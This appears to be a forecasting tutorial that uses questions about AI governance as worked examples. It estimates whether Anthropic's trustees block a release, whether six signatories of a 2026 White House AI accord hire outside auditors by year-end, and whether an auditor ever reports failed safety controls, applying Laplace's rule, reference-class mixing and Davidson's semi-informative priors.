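**By 31 December 2028, will Anthropic or a trustee confirm that the trust, or the directors it elected, stopped a release that the chief executive wanted?** Refusing to approve a required risk assessment should count if it prevents the release. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the trustees or their directors try to stop one. If their chance of succeeding is between 1 in 6, the rate for past guardians, and 1 in 2, the chance that they stop a release is about 2% to 5%. The public might never hear that they did, so an estimate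 of 2% or 3% seems reasonable.

A "no" on the last question would reveal very little, because both defenders and critics expect one. The trust's commentary in Anthropic's annual public benefit report could provide evidence sooner. Criticising a specific decision there would be much easier for the trustees than blocking a release, so if they never do it, forecasters should think it less likely that they would block one.

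## The White House accord's auditor deadline as a worked forecast

A forecast about the newest promise from AI companies can be scored within weeks, while forecasts about Anthropic's trust will take years to score. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Whether all six will do so is a simple enough question to work through in full, but it has the usual difficulty of a new institution because no accord quite like this one has reached a deadline before.

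### The accord and its deadlines

The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is two pages long and describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It should also have an independent "external auditor or evaluator" assess the controls, and an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

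The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding, and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him calling it "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026) described the terms more plainly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

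The accord had no dates until the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. According to the White House statement that followed, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, in the Jerusalem Post). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists all five commitments.

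| What each company should do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

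Only the last of these is an aim. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then wait a long time for the first report.

### A question that someone else can score

Nobody can score a forecast about auditors without knowing who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and could gain from stricter rules, but the accord does omit these definitions. The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the accord the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, whereas in the December statement the auditor monitors model safety.

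**Will all six companies that signed the accord have hired an outside auditor by 31 December 2026?** This forecast is dated 6 December 2026. The answer is yes if public evidence available by 31 January 2027 confirms that each company had an agreement in force on 31 December with an outside organisation that assesses the safety of its models or its safety controls. The evidence can come from the company, the auditor, the White House or an established news organisation. The auditor can be an accounting firm, a consultancy or a nonprofit evaluator, but not a subsidiary. Agreements signed before the accord count, but announced plans to hire an auditor do not. A White House statement that all six have complied is enough, even if it names no auditors. If any company remains unconfirmed, the answer is no.

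These rules are lenient because the promise is. A stricter question would require each company to name its auditor, describe what the auditor may examine, and disclose any other business between them. The two questions should get very different forecasts, so a forecaster who doesn't define what counts can claim success in almost any outcome.

### What happened to earlier promises

The closest precedent is a set of eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the previous administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to test their systems before release, partly by using independent experts.

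Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 smaller promises and searched public evidence up to the end of 2024 for signs that each company had kept them. The average company had kept 53%, and none had kept all 30. Of the five companies that later signed the accord, OpenAI had kept 25 promises, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Meta 20 and Nvidia 15. xAI had not signed the White House commitments.

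The scores may understate what the companies did, because Wang and colleagues gave no credit for anything a company kept private. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a company has some reason not to publish its security measures. The promises were also vaguely worded. Two researchers scored each one separately and at first disagreed in about a quarter of cases, which is a good reason to write down scoring rules before making a forecast.

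The second precedent had a firm date. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish safety frameworks setting out how they would handle severe risks. According to a list kept by the nonprofit evaluator METR, ten of the 16 had published something by then. IBM, Samsung and Mistral were among the six that had not.

Five of the accord's six companies were among those 16, and Nvidia joined the pledge later. All five published a framework on time, but xAI marked its document as a draft and applied it only to future models not yet in development. It promised a final version within three months and took about six. The five companies therefore all met their deadline only if that draft counts.

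The third precedent is Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the main American chemical industry association adopted for its members after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government records of toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It found no evidence that the programme had sped up members' progress, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox thought that self-regulation is hard to sustain without penalties, because companies can join for the good name and then do little. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) later estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

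This is discouraging, but it is mostly evidence about a different question, because the researchers measured pollution rather than whether companies completed an administrative step on time. In the 2000s the association required its members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, which is much closer to the accord's promise. But certification was a condition of membership, and the accord has no comparable penalty.

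### Turning the records into counts

The same record can produce several counts, and only some fit the question. None of the 16 companies kept all of its 2023 promises, but the auditor question concerns only one promise. The 53% average measures companies individually, while the question requires every company to comply. It is better to count promises, treating each as a success only if the whole group kept it.

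Of the 30 promises, the only two that all 16 companies kept were to report what their models can do and to join a forum for sharing information. The five companies that later signed the accord kept at least seven promises in common. Four of those were about labelling AI-generated content, though Wang and colleagues note that companies without image or audio models got credit for them automatically. The five can't have kept more than 15 in common, because Nvidia kept only 15 in total.

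Laplace's rule turns such a count into a forecast. Suppose a forecaster begins by treating every possible success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n attempts, the chance of success on the next attempt is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

| Record | Count | Forecast from Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 promises kept by all 16 companies | 2 of 30 | 9% |
| 2023 promises kept by all five later accord signatories | 7 to 15 of 30 | 25% to 50% |
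| Seoul deadline met by all 16 companies | 0 of 1 | 33% |
| Seoul deadline met by the five, counting xAI's draft | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| Seoul deadline met by the five, not counting the draft | 0 of 1 | 33% |
| Responsible Care achieved its purpose | 0 of 1 | 33% |

Reclassifying a single case changes the forecast by 1 / (n + 2). That is about 3 percentage points with 30 cases but 33 points with one, so a judgment about one xAI document moves the Seoul forecast from 33% to 67%. With one case, the forecast depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption, which gives 50% when there are no cases.

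The rule also treats the 30 promises as interchangeable, although joining a forum is easier than protecting model weights from theft. These related promises by the same companies therefore contain less information than 30 separate agreements would.

### Why the sixth power is wrong

Another approach would be to estimate one company's chance of complying and raise it to the sixth power. Ten of 16 companies met the Seoul deadline, so Laplace's rule gives the next company a chance of 11/18, or 61%, which becomes 5% for all six. This assumes that the companies' decisions are independent, which is very unlikely here.

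The 2023 promises show how badly this assumption can fail. Multiplying the shares of promises that each of the 16 companies kept gives about a 1 in 100,000 chance that all of them keep any given promise. In fact, two of the 30 promises were kept by all 16. For the five companies that later signed the accord, the same multiplication gives 17%, but the share of promises that all five kept was between 23% and 50%. Companies tend to succeed and fail on the same promises because some promises are easier than others.

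Some of this dependence comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty. Suppose one counts xAI's draft, so that five out of five companies met the Seoul deadline. Laplace's rule gives the next company a chance of 6/7, and the sixth power of that is 40%. But if the next company does comply, the record becomes six out of six and the chance for the one after it rises to 7/8, then to 8/9, and so on. The chance that six more companies all comply is

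6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 = 6/12, or 50%

Each success is evidence that this kind of promise is easy to keep, which makes the next success more likely.

The companies also share a set of circumstances. The same task force is watching all six, they attend the same meetings, and none will want to be the only one without an auditor. If the White House loses interest, several may let the date pass together. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the task force presses the matter, in which case each company has a 97% chance of complying, and a 40% chance that it does not, in which case each has a 60% chance. Any one company then has an 82% chance. Treating the six as independent would give 31% for all of them, but the correct figure is

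0.6 × 0.97⁶ + 0.4 × 0.6⁶ = 52%

If the companies always acted together, the chance that all six comply would be 82%. That chance can never be higher than the least reliable company's chance of complying, which is a useful check on any forecast of this kind.

### Mixing the classes

None of the three classes is clearly right, so the next step is to weight each by how well it fits. These weights are judgments, much like the similarity ratings in the film-revenue experiments, and must add up to 100%. Readers who disagree can substitute their own.

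| Class | Chance that all comply | Weight | Reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul deadline, five companies | 67% | 40% | One specific action with a date, and mostly the same companies |
| 2023 promises, five companies | 35% | 30% | Also made to the White House, but vaguer and without dates |
| Responsible Care | 33% | 10% | A different industry, and researchers measured results |
| Broad prior | 50% | 20% | Allows for none of the classes fitting |

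The 35% forecast starts from 11 promises, the middle of the range of 7 to 15. Laplace's rule gives 12/32, or 38%, and the forecast should be a little lower because adding a sixth company can only reduce the number of promises that everyone kept. The Seoul figure counts xAI's draft because the auditor question is similarly lenient.

The *broad prior* is the forecast someone would make without any of the three classes. Leaving it out would force the forecast to fall between 33% and 67% before any other evidence, even if all three classes were badly chosen. Here it is 50%, the value Laplace's rule gives with no cases. Someone who thinks most corporate promises fail could use 30%, which would lower the total by 4 points.

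The mixture is 0.4 × 67% + 0.3 × 35% + 0.1 × 33% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 51%. This figure comes from averaging classes that disagree, though someone who knew nothing might give a similar answer.

### Updating on the case

The next step is to update the forecast with what is known about this particular promise, using the rule O = Q × R. Q is the prior odds, which the mixture puts at about 1.02, and O is the odds after taking a piece of evidence into account. R is how many times more likely that evidence would be if all six companies were going to comply than if at least one was not. The values of R here are rough judgments.

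The first piece of evidence is that the companies agreed to the deadline only four weeks in advance, when they must have had some idea whether they could meet it. The task force also seems likely to notice if they don't. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the task force began work in October, it told the companies to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A company that expected to miss the date could have asked for a later one or for the softer wording of the board-meeting commitment. This supports an R of 2.

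The promise is also easier to keep because it is lenient. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, reported Anthropic's choice of Accenture ten days before the accord, so Anthropic may need to do nothing more. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight, but that matters only for the strict question. OpenAI and Google have also let outside evaluators test models, and may be able to extend an existing relationship. An R of 1.5 seems fair. It would be higher if the Seoul class did not already include three companies with this kind of experience.

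The main evidence against a yes is that nobody has promised to announce the auditors. The Seoul promise was to publish a safety framework, so outsiders could see who had kept it, but a company can sign an audit contract without telling anyone. Nvidia and SpaceX have also been less open about outside evaluation than Anthropic or OpenAI, and a single unconfirmed company makes the answer no. The last week of December is a bad time to finish negotiating a contract. Together these points support an R of 0.6.

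The three ratios multiply to 2 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.8, which raises the odds from 1.02 to about 1.84, a probability of 65%. Multiplying them is valid only if each ratio reflects evidence not already included in the others. The first two overlap somewhat, because a near date is easier to agree to when the task is easy, so both are set lower than they would be if used alone.

Forecasting each company separately provides a check on the mixture's 65%. Suppose Anthropic has a 97% chance of a confirmed auditor, OpenAI 95%, Google 93%, Meta 88%, Nvidia 82% and SpaceX 80%. If the companies were independent, the chance that all six succeed would be 49%. If their outcomes were as closely linked as possible, it would be 80%, the same as SpaceX's chance. The mixture's 65% falls about halfway between, so the two methods are at least compatible. If the mixture had given 90%, the forecaster would have had to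 raise the figure for SpaceX or lower the total.

### How much the answer moves

The table changes one choice at a time and keeps R at 1.8.

| Choice | Before the case evidence | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as stated | 51% | 65% |
| 60% on Seoul, 10% on the 2023 promises | 57% | 70% |
| 60% on the 2023 promises, 10% on Seoul | 41% | 56% |
| 60% on Responsible Care, 10% on each of the others | 40% | 55% |
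| Stated weights, but xAI's draft does not count | 37% | 52% |
| Stated weights, but all 16 companies in both AI classes | 29% | 43% |
| Seoul alone, five companies | 67% | 78% |
| 2023 promises alone, all 16 companies | 9% | 16% |

(The broad prior keeps its 20% in every row except the last two.)

Changing the weights moves the forecast between 55% and 70%. Replacing the five companies with the original 16 has a larger effect, lowering it from 65% to 43% with the same weights. Someone who used only one class could defend anything from 16% to 78%. Two careful forecasters would therefore disagree mostly because of who they included in the class, rather than because of their arithmetic.

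There are good reasons to prefer the five companies. The records of IBM and Samsung are little help in predicting what OpenAI will do, and the accord's signatories include most of the leading developers. But choosing only these five also removes most of the failures, and a forecaster who wanted a high number would make the same choice. Choosing the members of the class before looking at their results would help guard against this, but that was impossible here because Wang and colleagues had already published the scores by company and the missing Seoul frameworks were well known.

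The judgment about R matters about as much. Halving it to 0.9 lowers the final forecast to 48%, and doubling it to 3.6 raises it to 79%. A forecaster with good information about the contracts, such as a lawyer who had seen four of them, could reasonably use a ratio far outside that range, and the choice of class would then matter much less.

The 65% forecast illustrates the method, and its second digit means very little. Its Brier score will be 0.12 if all six companies comply and 0.42 if they don't. One result can't show which weights were right, since even the person who forecast 43% expected to be wrong fairly often. The forecast for the strict question should be much lower, perhaps 15%, because the companies have not promised to name their auditors or disclose what they may examine. In 2023 they promised to test for a stated list of risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they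 had covered the whole list.

### Events that have never happened

The harder questions about the accord concern events with no record at all, such as whether an auditor hired under it will ever report publicly that a company's safety controls don't work. With zero successes in zero attempts, Laplace's rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance, and such a report is far less likely than that.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed a method for such cases in *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021). He wanted to estimate when someone would build *artificial general intelligence*, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. The priors are semi-informative because they use basic facts, such as how long people have been trying to build it, but leave out detailed evidence about how close they are.

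Davidson's method requires the forecaster to decide when the attempts began, what counts as one attempt, and how likely the first attempt was to succeed. If that first chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success on the next attempt is

1 / (N + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2. If each year since 1956, when the field of AI got its name, counts as one attempt, the rule would have given researchers a 95% chance of success within the first 20 years. Davidson thought this absurd. He looked at how often other ambitious technologies and major discoveries had succeeded, and settled on a first-year chance of around 1 in 300. After 64 years of failure, the chance falls to 1 in 364 for the next year, and is about 4% for the 16 years to 2036. He also counted attempts by the growth in research effort and computing power, which had sped up. His central estimate across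 these methods was 8%.

The same formula works for the auditor's report. If one attempt is one company's audits over one year, six companies make 18 attempts in three years. The chance of at least one critical public report in m attempts is m / (N + m − 1).

| Chance in the first company-year | Chance of a critical report within three years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
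| 1 in 50 | 27% |
| 1 in 200 | 8% |

This table shows the main objection to semi-informative priors. The answer depends almost entirely on the first-attempt chance, and with no successes to count, the forecaster has to estimate that chance from cases that seem similar. A forecaster who thinks of financial auditors, who sometimes publish damaging opinions about their clients, might start at 1 in 50. Another who thinks of consultants, whose clients usually decide what gets published, might start at 1 in 200. They would still be arguing about reference classes, just one step earlier. The unit matters too. If each year counts as one attempt, instead of each company's year, a first-attempt chance of 1 in 50 gives only 6% within three years, unless the forecaster raises that chance to match.

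Davidson's method still has two advantages over a guess. It makes the forecaster state the first-attempt chance, which others can then challenge, and it sets how much each company-year without a critical report should lower the forecast. The rule is (s + 1) / (n + N), where s is the number of critical reports, n is the number of company-years observed, and 1/N is the first-attempt chance. If that chance is 1 in 50, a year without a critical report from any of the six companies should hardly change the forecast, lowering the chance for the next company-year from 2% to 1.8%. A single critical report that year would raise it to 3.6%.
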